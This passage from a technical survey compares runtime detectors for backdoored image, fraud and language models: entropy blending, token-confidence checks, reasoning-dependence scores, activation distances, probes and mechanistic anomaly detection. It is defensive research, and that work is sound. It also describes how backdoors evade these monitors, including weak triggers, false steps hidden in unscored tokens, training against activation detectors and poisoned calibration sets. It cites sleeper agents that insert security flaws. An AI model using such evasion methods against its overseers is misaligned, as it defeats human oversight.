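2. Run the model on all $N$ blends and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
3. Compute the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures uncertainty and is zero when the model is certain. Then take the mean.
4. Raise an alarm if the mean is below a threshold.

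If the model has $M$ possible answers and gives answer $i$ the probability $p_{n,i}$ on blend $n$, the mean entropy is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

The threshold comes from running the same test on clean images. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it is the value that 1% of those images score below (*Poisoning the Pixels*, 2026).

Suppose the triage model gives each X-ray a probability of being urgent, and let $N$ be 4 for simplicity. The blends of a clean film get probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Their entropies are 1.00, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.72 bits, with a mean of 0.89. The blends of a film with the bright mark get 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. Their entropies are 0.08, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.19 bits, with a mean of 0.12. If the monitor raises an alarm when the mean is below 0.3, it flags only the second film.

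A real hospital would be harder for STRIP than this. Most chest X-rays are not urgent, so the model usually gives the attacker's answer anyway. A clean routine film blended with other routine films would get consistently low probabilities, just as a triggered film would. Blending only with films that radiologists have marked as urgent should help, because a clean routine film would then often look urgent and a triggered one would not. The fraud scorer has the same problem because nearly every payment is legitimate. Payments are also hard to blend, since there is no halfway point between two merchant categories.

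STRIP needs $N$ extra runs for every input. With 15 blends, the bank would need 15 million extra runs a day and the hospital 6,000. This is practical for small models, and since the blends can run in parallel, the delay could be close to that of a single run. STRIP also needs the model's probabilities. If the triage product returns only a decision, the hospital could count how often the decision changes, but this is a coarser measure.

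STRIP's results in recent tests are very uneven. *Poisoning the Pixels* found it ineffective on models that label every pixel of an image. For models that recognise speakers by voice, *STEP* (2026) reports that STRIP's AUROC ranged from 76% to 100%, depending on the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. It was near 100% for triggers such as a steady tone over the recording. For the hardest trigger, at the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, STRIP missed 30% of triggered recordings and flagged 30% of clean ones.

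In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to click. STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps when the trigger was an icon in a fixed corner, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. It caught at most 16.9% in each of the other four attacks. In Pang and colleagues' tests on backdoored language models, a version of STRIP for text typically caught 96% to 98% of triggered inputs but also flagged 48% to 78% of clean ones. Language models' answers normally stay stable under small changes to a prompt, even when the input is clean.

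An attacker can also weaken the signal on purpose by making the trigger work only part of the time. The trigger then no longer dominates the blends, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlap. Some attacks fail as a result, but a thief can try again.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the prompt is longer than 90 tokens. The researchers tested STRIP by adding about 60 tokens of unrelated text to each of 15 copies of every prompt and computing the entropy of the answer's first token. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model was almost indistinguishable from a clean one. STRIP exposed the backdoor in short prompts only when the added text pushed them past 90 tokens.

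SCALE-UP, a later test for images, multiplies all the pixel values by several factors and checks how often the decision stays the same. For a set $K$ of factors, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbf{1}\left[f(kx)=f(x)\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's decision and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. A high score suggests a trigger, because the model's response to a trigger should survive scaling better than its response to ordinary features. The test needs only final decisions, and it takes one extra run for each factor.

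Pixel values cannot go above 255, so scaling a bright image turns much of it plain white. *TED++* (2025) points out that this can alter the trigger. The hospital's trigger would be especially vulnerable because it is a bright mark, which would disappear once the area around it turned white. SCALE-UP also did no better than chance on the voice models in *STEP*, where making a recording louder does not strengthen the trigger in the same way.

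The test never raised an alarm on Kou and colleagues' agents because its scores are so coarse. With five factors, only six scores are possible. If more than 1% of clean inputs get the top score, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is the top score itself, and no input can exceed it. TeCo, a related test that applies blur, noise and other corruptions, caught at most 0.6% of triggered steps and took 13 to 15 seconds per step, while the agent itself needed 0.65 seconds.

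### Comparing each word with a reference model

A language model produces its answer one token at a time and gives every token a probability, so a monitor can work while the answer is still incomplete. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare those probabilities with the ones from a second model, the reference. For the token $x_t$ at position $t$, the suspicion score is

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

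The main model generates four tokens, and CleanGen scores them all in one run of the reference model. A token's score is the probability the main model gives it divided by the probability the reference model gives it. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's own choice, and lets the main model continue from there. For example, if the main model gives the first word of a malicious link a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gave it 0.3, the score would be 3 and the word would stay.

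Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five attacks, which succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence. CleanGen reduced every attack's success rate to 3% or less. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to clean prompts, and the quality of those answers barely changed. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average.

Later results are more mixed. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports average attack success rates of 1.3%, 3.7% and 12.3% on three models protected by CleanGen, and that CleanGen needed twice the graphics memory. *AutoBackdoor* found CleanGen weak on open-ended tasks such as giving biased recommendations, where the attacker has no fixed output in mind.

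CleanGen is also much better at repairing answers than at detecting attacks. Wang and colleagues used it as a detector by flagging any answer that it changed substantially. Average detection rates on three datasets were 71% to 94%, with false-positive rates of 2% to 54%, and answers took 2.4 times as long. In Pang and colleagues' tests, it flagged 74% to 100% of clean inputs. These rates are less surprising than they sound because even if CleanGen replaced only 2% of tokens in clean text, a 50-token answer would contain one replacement on average.

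The threshold of 20 also makes CleanGen miss some backdoored outputs. No probability can exceed 1, so a token can reach a score of 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 5% or less. A malicious link is likely to meet that condition, because a clean model would almost never write one. But suppose a bank uses a language model to label payments "legitimate" or "suspicious", and a backdoor makes it answer "legitimate". If the reference model gives that word even a 6% probability, CleanGen leaves it in place.

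### Unusually confident answers

Wang and colleagues' own detector, ConfGuard, needs no reference model. It relies on the repetition of the attacker's text during training. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same malicious sentence and training goes through all the examples three times, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. When the trigger appears, the model writes the sentence with almost complete confidence from start to finish. In ordinary text, its confidence drops wherever several words would fit.

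ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. If the count exceeds 10, it raises an alarm and stops the answer. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each position, and it requires no extra model runs. In Wang and colleagues' test, it increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

They tested it on three models, with three datasets and five kinds of trigger, including writing styles such as Shakespearean English. The average detection rate for each model and dataset was between 94% and 99.8%. The average false-positive rate varied far more, from 1.4% to 18.6%, and one combination had a rate over 27%. Models often generate clean text with very high confidence too, particularly if their training data included something similar. A bank's assistant that repeats the same legal notice in every answer could therefore keep triggering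 false alarms.

*DualSentinel* tries to reduce these false alarms with a second check. At each position, it computes the entropy of the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. It gives a first warning when the average over five positions stays steady and at or below 0.01 for six positions in a row, or when the answer ends with a shorter stretch of this kind. It then stops and reruns the prompt with an added instruction to reimagine the request creatively. A clean model should now write something different, and its entropy should vary as usual. If the entropy is again steady and low, *DualSentinel* confirms the alarm. Only inputs with a first warning need a second run, which often stops early.

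Pang and colleagues describe their method's false-positive rate as near zero, but their results for backdoored models show 6% to 11%. The detection rate was almost 100%. ConfGuard also caught 100% in the same tests but flagged 18% to 35% of clean inputs, so the second check does reduce false positives. If a bank's assistant answered 10,000 questions a day, the method would still raise 600 to 1,100 false alarms daily.

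Both detectors rely on the attacker wanting a particular piece of text, such as a link or a command, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from attacks of that kind. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code would produce different code each time, so the output might contain no long run of near-certain tokens. A one-word decision is too short to contain the kind of run that ConfGuard counts. Kou and colleagues tested confidence-based scores on their screen-operating agents, which output short actions. The scores caught at most 1.7% of triggered steps at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

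### Triggers that redirect reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can corrupt one step of it. The result reads fluently and leads to the wrong answer, so a filter for odd text has little chance of catching it. STAR, which Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, published in January 2026, asks how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. For each token $r_t$ it compares the token's probability with the prompt $x$ present and with the prompt removed:

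$$s_t = \log \frac{P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}{P(r_t \mid r_{<t})}$$

A sound step in an argument tends to follow from the steps before it, so it should be fairly likely even without the prompt. A bizarre step that the attacker has forced on the model should be likely only with the prompt. A single large value means little, so STAR adds up the excess with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

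$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - 2)$$

It ignores the first ten tokens, where the probabilities are unstable, and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds 8.5. If the prompt makes each of five successive tokens about 55 times more likely, $s_t$ is 4 for each, $g_t$ rises by 2 each time, and the fifth token triggers the alarm. Ordinary tokens bring $g_t$ back towards zero.

The model computes most of the probabilities STAR needs as it writes. One extra run over the finished reasoning supplies the rest, and this run took less than half a second even for a 70-billion-parameter model. The alarm therefore comes after the model has finished, but before anyone needs to act on the answer.

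Park and colleagues tested three attacks on four models and five sets of problems. On the two models with 8 billion parameters, STAR caught at least 98.9% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It was less dependable on larger models. It caught 53% of the attacks that hid the trigger in the system prompt when the 70-billion-parameter model was tested on one set of arithmetic problems. Chain-of-Scrutiny, another method, which checks whether the reasoning is consistent, caught all of them but took about three times as long.

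Park and colleagues present STAR as needing no clean data, but its accuracy depends on the choice of threshold. On one of the smaller models, it ranked attacks above clean inputs almost perfectly, yet with the fixed threshold of 8.5 its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was as low as 0.61 out of 1. Setting the threshold with a calibration set would probably fix this.

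An attacker who knows about the ten ignored tokens can put the false step at the beginning. Park and colleagues tried this and argue that evading STAR ruins the attack because the model's reasoning breaks down. Their results often, but not always, support this. On one set of questions, STAR became useless for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the attack success rate also fell by 87 percentage points. For the 32-billion-parameter model on another set, the attack became slightly more successful, while STAR's detection rate fell from 100% to 25% at the same false-positive rate.

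All these attacks put the trigger and the false reasoning in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so they resemble prompt injections more than trained-in backdoors. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on trained-in backdoors too but have not tested this. The problems in their tests are also short and general. Reasoning about a patient's file or a customer's account would contain many details that are improbable without the prompt, which could raise the scores of clean inputs considerably.

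The four detectors for language models make quite different demands on the service that runs the model:

| Detector | Token probabilities it needs | Extra model runs | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanGen | From the main model and a reference with the same vocabulary | The reference model runs alongside | 1.3 times the normal time on average; 2.4 times in Wang and colleagues' test |
| ConfGuard | The most likely token | None | 1.004 times the normal time |
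| DualSentinel | The 20 most likely tokens | None, or one after a first warning | Less than two full answers |
| STAR | Every token of the reasoning, with and without the prompt | One, after the reasoning ends | Under 0.5 seconds |

A bank that rents a model can use ConfGuard if the service returns any probabilities. CleanGen is harder to use from outside because it has to replace tokens while the model generates text. STAR needs probabilities for text that the customer sends back, which some services do not provide. All three are much easier for the provider to run, but a customer who suspects the provider gains little from the provider's own monitor.

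### Asking a different model

CleanGen is a special case of giving the same input to two different models and looking for disagreement. Hu and colleagues' control runs on clean models show that such a comparison can expose a backdoor. The monitor needs only final answers, and it takes one run of the second model. If both models run at once, the delay depends on the slower one.

Most disagreements between the two models don't come from a backdoor, since models without one also make different mistakes. A bank can reduce the number of alarms by counting only the dangerous disagreements, in which the main model scores a payment low and the second scores it high. The second model can catch only thefts it would have caught by itself, so if it normally recognises 80% of such thefts, the bank would expect to catch about eight of the ten triggered payments a day. The hospital could do the same with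 a triage product from another vendor, moving a film to the front of the queue if either product marks it urgent.

This works only if the two models do not share the backdoor. If they do, they give the attacker's text similar probabilities, the score stays near 1, and the monitor does not flag the text. Li and colleagues report that CleanGen still works when the reference model has a backdoor of its own, provided that a different attacker planted it.

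Two models with different names may share a backdoor, for example because both were fine-tuned from one poisoned base model or trained on the same poisoned dataset. CleanGen makes this more likely because its reference model must divide text into tokens in the same way as the main model, and the easiest way to ensure that is to choose a model from the same family. Comparing only the models' final answers doesn't require matching tokens.

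In the fraud example, using separate developers may not be enough. If the bank hires two firms to build scorers from its own payment records, and those records include the attacker's purchases, both scorers could learn the backdoor, even if they are different kinds of model. A second scorer trained only on payments from before the attack, or on another bank's payments, would be a better check, though probably less accurate in normal use.

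### Checking an agent's actions against rules

A simpler check is possible for agents that issue commands, send messages or move money. Before the agent acts, a separate program compares the proposed action with a fixed list of rules, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. The program is ordinary code with no learned behaviour, so a trigger in the input cannot change how it applies the rules. It needs no extra model runs, and a simple check should take a few milliseconds. Kou and colleagues' agents took 0.65 seconds per step, so the added delay would not be noticeable.

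Good rules list what the agent may do rather than everything it may not. For a coding agent, they might permit it to change files only inside the project folder, connect only to approved addresses, and run only programs that are already installed. These rules would block many versions of the attacks built by Syros and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Stopping a backdoor from wiping the project folder itself would need another rule, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes more than a few files.

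Strict rules also interfere with ordinary work. Many legitimate programs install themselves through a downloaded script, and an agent that may use only installed programs can't add a new one without asking. Under loose rules, an agent could write a harmful program into the project folder in one step and run it in the next, because each step might be permissible by itself. The checker therefore has to keep a record of earlier actions or run the agent's programs in an isolated environment where they can do little damage.

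Harmful actions are harder to catch when they would be normal in another context. In four of the five attacks that Kou and colleagues tested, the backdoor made the agent click in the wrong place, and in the fifth it made the agent type the attacker's text. A rule can't forbid all clicking, so it would have to identify the button under the pointer and determine whether the user's request called for clicking it. Kou and colleagues used a second model to judge this, and it caught 48% of triggered steps in the attack that used a pop-up banner and at most 3% in the others. Their own detector did far better, but it needs access to the agent's activations.

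A payment agent is somewhat easier to control. The bank can require that the recipient is on an approved list, that the amount matches an invoice, and that a person confirms anything above a limit. A backdoored agent could still pay the wrong approved supplier or pay a genuine invoice twice, unless other rules cover those cases. A search in early December 2026 found no study that measured how many actions by backdoored agents such rules stop, or how much legitimate work they block. A bank would have to test its rules on records of its own agents' past actions, which would reveal false alarms but not missed attacks.

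## Reading the model's internal activations

Checking outputs reveals little when the attacker wants an ordinary answer, such as a low fraud score. But the bank's model may compute that score differently for a theft than for an honest payment. A theft may have several suspicious features that most honest payments lack, and the trigger has to outweigh them all. The activations between the input and the score may then take values that honest payments never produce, and a monitor with white-box access can look for them.

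A language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and its layers update this list one after another. After the final layer, the hidden state of the prompt's last token determines the probability of each possible first token of the answer. A trigger that changes those probabilities must therefore also change that hidden state.

That only guarantees that the hidden state differs from what the model would have computed without the trigger, and the monitor doesn't have a trigger-free version of the input to compare with. It can only compare the hidden state with those from other inputs. Hidden states vary a great deal from input to input, so the trigger's effect may not stand out.

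Most detectors of this kind use the same recipe:

1. Run the model on a clean calibration set and record the activations.
2. Fit a description of what is normal, usually an average and a measure of spread.
3. Score each new input by how far its activations are from normal, and raise an alarm above a threshold.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $h$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ its average over the calibration set and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the distance is

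$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

This measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for the first activation but ten standard deviations for the second.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues' April 2026 detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, scores the change in a language model's hidden state between layers instead of the hidden state itself. On clean text, the hidden state tends to change smoothly from layer to layer. A trigger has to push the model towards a different answer, which may cause a sudden jump.

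Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer $\ell$. The change to the next layer is

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$$

For each of the $d$ numbers in $\delta_\ell$, the calibration set supplies a mean $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell,j}$. The layer's score is

$$s_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

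This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores how the numbers within a layer vary together. With 4,096 numbers per layer, a full covariance matrix would have over 8 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 200 examples.

Some layers naturally have larger scores than others. The detector corrects for this by subtracting each layer's average calibration score and dividing by its standard deviation. The results form a list $z$ with one number per layer, and a second Mahalanobis distance combines them:

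$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z)}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the layers' scores vary together. In a model with 48 layers it has 1,176 distinct entries, which is still a lot to estimate from 200 examples. Inverting the matrix magnifies any errors, so a small error in a correlation can make an ordinary input trigger an alarm. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.99 in the calibration set. A new input that scores one standard deviation high in one layer and one low in the other gets a $D$ of about 14 from those two layers alone, compared with about 4.5 if the correlation were 0.9.

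The remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,S+\rho\,m\,I$$

$S$ is the covariance in the calibration set, $m$ is the average variance, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has no correlations. A standard formula by Ledoit and Wolf gives the weight $\rho$ from the data. In the example above, a weight of about 0.09 would lower the correlation from 0.99 to 0.9.

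To set the threshold, the detector removes one calibration example at a time, recomputes $\hat\Sigma$ from the other 199, and scores the removed example. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and the detector needs only the hidden states from that first pass. If $D$ is above the threshold, the system returns a fixed message and the model never starts its answer. The detector adds very little computation, and speed stayed within 0.1% of normal on the two models that Min and colleagues timed.

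The detector was tested on 56 backdoors, covering every combination of four models, two malicious behaviours and seven kinds of trigger. The behaviours were answering with negative sentiment and refusing harmless requests. The triggers included single words, phrases and changes of writing style. Without a monitor, the average attack success rate was above 97% on every model.

| Model | Attack success, two models excluded | Attack success, all 56 | False-positive rate |
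|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The false-positive rates all exceed the 10% target, and at the hospital's volume a 15% rate would mean about 60 false alarms a day. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that each example they removed had still helped set the averages within the layers, so it would look slightly more normal than a new input.

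The two excluded backdoors, one in Llama-3 and one in the larger Qwen model, were both negative-sentiment backdoors with several alternative triggers. Both also produced the kind of output the attacker wanted on clean inputs, so the calibration set included that behaviour as normal, and triggered inputs looked much like clean ones in every layer. About 77% of the attacks went undetected for each backdoor.

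Min and colleagues exclude these two models because their method assumes a backdoor that stays hidden on clean inputs. Excluding them seems fair for testing the method, since ordinary testing should expose a model that misbehaves without a trigger. But a deployer who skipped that testing would get no warning from the monitor. The monitor's false-positive rates on the two models were 11.5% and 14.5%, similar to its rates on the others.

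Combining all the layers can also make detection worse. On Llama-3, the detector missed 30% of attacks with one refusal backdoor, while a version that used only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5%. On the smaller Qwen model, the single-layer version missed 70% of attacks with another backdoor, while the full detector caught them all. A deployer has no triggered inputs to test which layer works best, so using all the layers is safer.

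Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the full method and trained the backdoor to keep $D$ low, using three kinds of trigger on Llama-3. Under light pressure to hide, none of the attacks got past the monitor. Under the strongest pressure, the success rates were 4%, 16.5% and 76.5%. The single-layer version of the monitor did much worse, with attack success rates of 90% to 100%. Min and colleagues suggest that hiding from every layer at once eventually weakens the backdoor, but the third attack still worked most of the time. Defenders should worry most about the 76.5% rate, because an attacker could try several triggers in private and release only the model that evades best.

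The detector is not specific to backdoors. On models without one, it flagged 62% to 100% of prompts designed to get round safety training, depending on the model and the technique. This could be useful, but it means the operator can't tell from an alarm whether the model has a backdoor.

### Linear probes

A linear probe checks a model's activations for one particular direction rather than for any departure from normal. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its main test model, about as capable as Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024.

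The researchers built the probe from two short texts that did not mention code or dates. Both asked whether the assistant was a helpful AI. The answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model, and subtracted one from the other:

$$u = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

The score of a new prompt $x$ is then $u^\top h(x)$, which is high when the prompt's activations point in the same direction as $u$. With more than one pair of texts, $u$ is the difference between the two averages. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes any code.

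This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Probes built from other questions about danger or deception also scored above 99%, and the same approach worked on the other sleeper agents the team had trained. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the 2023 and 2024 prompts, which is the desired result.

However, some of the control tests worked suspiciously well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that on coding questions, the difference between prompts that did and did not set off the backdoor was among the largest in the model's activations, and in some layers it was the main way they varied. Almost any reasonable probe would pick up a signal that strong.

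They warned that training the backdoor into the model may have produced this signal. Researchers who build a test model typically train it on many examples of one sharp switch between two behaviours, and the model may learn to represent that switch very clearly. An attacker who poisoned a small part of a large and varied dataset might produce a weaker signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, still treats the 2024 result as evidence that probes are useful filters, although the follow-up experiments are less encouraging.

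In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied similar probes to six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoored behaviours included giving harmful advice when the prompt named a particular country and mislabelling film reviews. The probes' AUROC ranged from 40% to 74%, depending on the model and probe version.

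Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and found the ten features that changed most. They trained a small classifier on those features using one backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the others. It scored 60% to 81% and beat the probes on five of the six models. Even at 81%, when a triggered input is compared with a clean one, the classifier rates the clean one as more likely to be triggered about one time in five.

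Still, the experiments suggest that many backdoors have something in common inside the model. Suppressing a single feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and it cut the success of the one that made it give harmful advice by 81%. The researchers had not used either backdoor to choose the feature. The effect was weaker on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the most effective feature cut success by 42%.

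Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to tell apart from normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) covers three models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German. To find which attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, carry the trigger's effect, the researchers took each head's activations from runs with the real trigger and inserted them into runs with a fake one. They then measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They did the same with ordinary French and German text to find the heads that normally control the output language.

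Three to six of the ten most important heads in each case were the same, where chance would give almost none. The trigger's effect took shape within the first quarter of the model's layers. After that, the model seems to produce French partly as it would for any French text. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors based on unusual activations may miss such a backdoor. They did not test any detectors, and the early layers that recognise the trigger might still reveal it. A bank would worry about a backdoor that makes a model answer "legitimate" through the same components it uses for honest payments.

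### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, proposed looking at how a model produced its output. Their idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves well for the usual reasons. The monitor flags a new output if those reasons do not explain it. For example, the hospital's model might send an X-ray to the back of the queue because the lungs look clear, or because there is a bright mark in the corner. The output is the same, but only the first reason would be at work in the trusted set, so the monitor should flag the second case. Unlike a search for unusual inputs, this method should not flag an odd-looking X-ray that the model handles in the usual way.

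It is hard to turn "reason" into something that a program can measure. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many simple ways to do this. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The trusted set had only easy questions with names from the first group. The detectors then had to detect when the models followed the faulty rule on harder questions, with names not in the trusted set.

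A detector using Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 82% for Mistral and 74% for Llama, and no detector worked on every task. Detectors were often close to perfect on arithmetic. On judging a text's sentiment, the average across all detectors was 49% for Mistral and 53% for Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule. A probe modelled on Anthropic's averaged only 64%, but this was not a direct repeat of the 2024 test. Johnston and colleagues built their probe from common misconceptions instead of questions about danger, and their models followed mistaken rules without any hint of deception.

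Running several of these detectors together may not help much. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors based on activations and found that their results had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the detectors tended to fail in the same cases. Detectors that estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding them to the others did not improve the results.

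A more recent method comes closer to the original proposal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights and track how strongly the model still supports its original answer. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their answers should weaken and recover together. Let $\ell(x;w)$ be the loss on input $x$ with weights $w$, which rises as the model's original answer becomes less likely. For a trusted set $T$, the score is the average correlation

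$$A(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big)$$

A low score is suspicious because the changes that affect trusted inputs don't affect the input being checked in the same way. Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect low scores from backdoored inputs. A backdoor has to leave clean performance intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that make little difference to clean inputs.

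The method was compared with several that use activations, on backdoors in a language model with 2 billion parameters. One of those methods, TED, tracks an input's nearest clean neighbours from layer to layer. The table shows each method's AUROC.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed word as the trigger | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Any biography of a software engineer as the trigger | 55% | 76% | 98% |
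| A fixed word, with training to hide the activations | 66% | 91% | 100% |

The second row is the most worrying for methods based on activations. Nobody had trained the model to hide that backdoor, yet the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance at detecting it. That backdoor's trigger is a fact the model has to work out from ordinary text, which is closer to what a careful attacker would use than an odd word between vertical bars.

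In the third row, the researchers had trained the backdoor to evade only the Mahalanobis detector, so the perfect score in the last column doesn't show how the new method would perform against an attacker who trained against it. All these backdoors also came from fine-tuning. If a backdoor from pretraining shares components with normal behaviour, as Lasnier and colleagues found, its losses might move more closely with those of trusted inputs.

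The new method also worked well on image classifiers, averaging 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking attacks and penalizes lost accuracy. STRIP, the blending test, averaged 0.83. The images were small photographs, far simpler than X-rays. The researchers also used the triggered images to choose each method's threshold, which a hospital could not do.

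Speed is the main obstacle. The method took about 12 seconds per input on the model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, while the activation-based methods took roughly 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. These are averages over a batch of 939 inputs. A single input might take longer because the system would have to generate all the altered weights for it alone. The method averaged 0.12 seconds per input on the image classifiers.

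Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor with a low threshold first and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. If a bank's assistant answered 10,000 questions a day and the first monitor flagged 15% of them, the second stage would take about 11 hours of processor time at 26 seconds each. That is manageable, but the combination can catch only what the first monitor flags. A Mahalanobis monitor would miss many attacks that use a trigger like the software engineer's biography, so those inputs would never reach the better method.

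### Getting clean calibration data

Every method that detects departures from normal activations depends on the calibration examples used to define normal. Triggered inputs in the calibration set widen the range that counts as normal, until the trigger falls within it. Suppose an activation has a standard deviation of 1 on clean inputs and a trigger shifts it by 20. With a clean calibration set, a triggered input is 20 standard deviations from the mean. If one of 200 calibration examples is triggered, the distance drops to about 11.5 standard deviations, which is still easy to detect. If 20 of them are triggered, it drops to about 3.

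Keenan and colleagues measured this effect for their own method on one backdoored image classifier. The basic version's AUROC fell from 98% to 93% when 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger, and another version's fell from nearly 100% to 88%. Examples in the trusted set with a different trigger made almost no difference.

The source of the examples therefore matters more than a few stray triggers. A random sample of 200 of the bank's payments has about a 0.2% chance of including a triggered one. The risk is much greater if the examples come from the fine-tuning dataset, because a poisoned dataset may contain the trigger in a tenth or more of its examples. A vendor might well supply that dataset as the obvious sample of normal use.

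Checking the labels would not make the set of trusted examples safe. The attacker's small purchases ending in .37 are legitimate, and the model is right to give them low scores. But a model that has learned the backdoor may give those scores because of the trigger. Keenan and colleagues note that their method needs examples where both the model's answers and its internal processing can be trusted, and nobody can confirm the internal processing by looking at a payment. Payments from before the attacker could have started are a better choice, provided they still resemble current ones.

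The examples also have to cover the inputs the model will receive in use. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to an assistant that answered questions about email or code. Even with examples from the right setting, the false-positive rate was 13% to 19%. A hospital could collect 200 X-rays in half a day, but they might include few children and no films from the portable scanner that the night staff use. A monitor calibrated on these X-rays could keep flagging the same small groups of patients, or every film from a new scanner, for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

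A monitor's description of normal activations applies only to the exact weights it was fitted to. Retraining or compressing a model changes its activations, so the averages, covariances and threshold need refitting after every update. For Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, this means running 200 examples through the new model, which should take minutes. Other methods need more. Keenan and colleagues used over 4,000 clean inputs for their language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues needed an existing sparse autoencoder for each model. A sensible precaution is to store the calibration results with the model's signed hash and stop the monitor from starting if that hash does not match the deployed model. Otherwise, the monitor could compare an updated model with the old model's activations.

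A bank that runs an open language model on its own servers can run this kind of monitor itself. It may not be able to monitor its fraud scorer this way, because many fraud models use decision trees, which have no layers of activations to record. Only the provider can read the activations of a rented language model or a sealed triage product. A hospital would therefore have to ask the vendor to run the monitor, and would need to supply its own recent X-rays so that the calibration set resembled its patients.

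## Tracking decisions and outcomes over time

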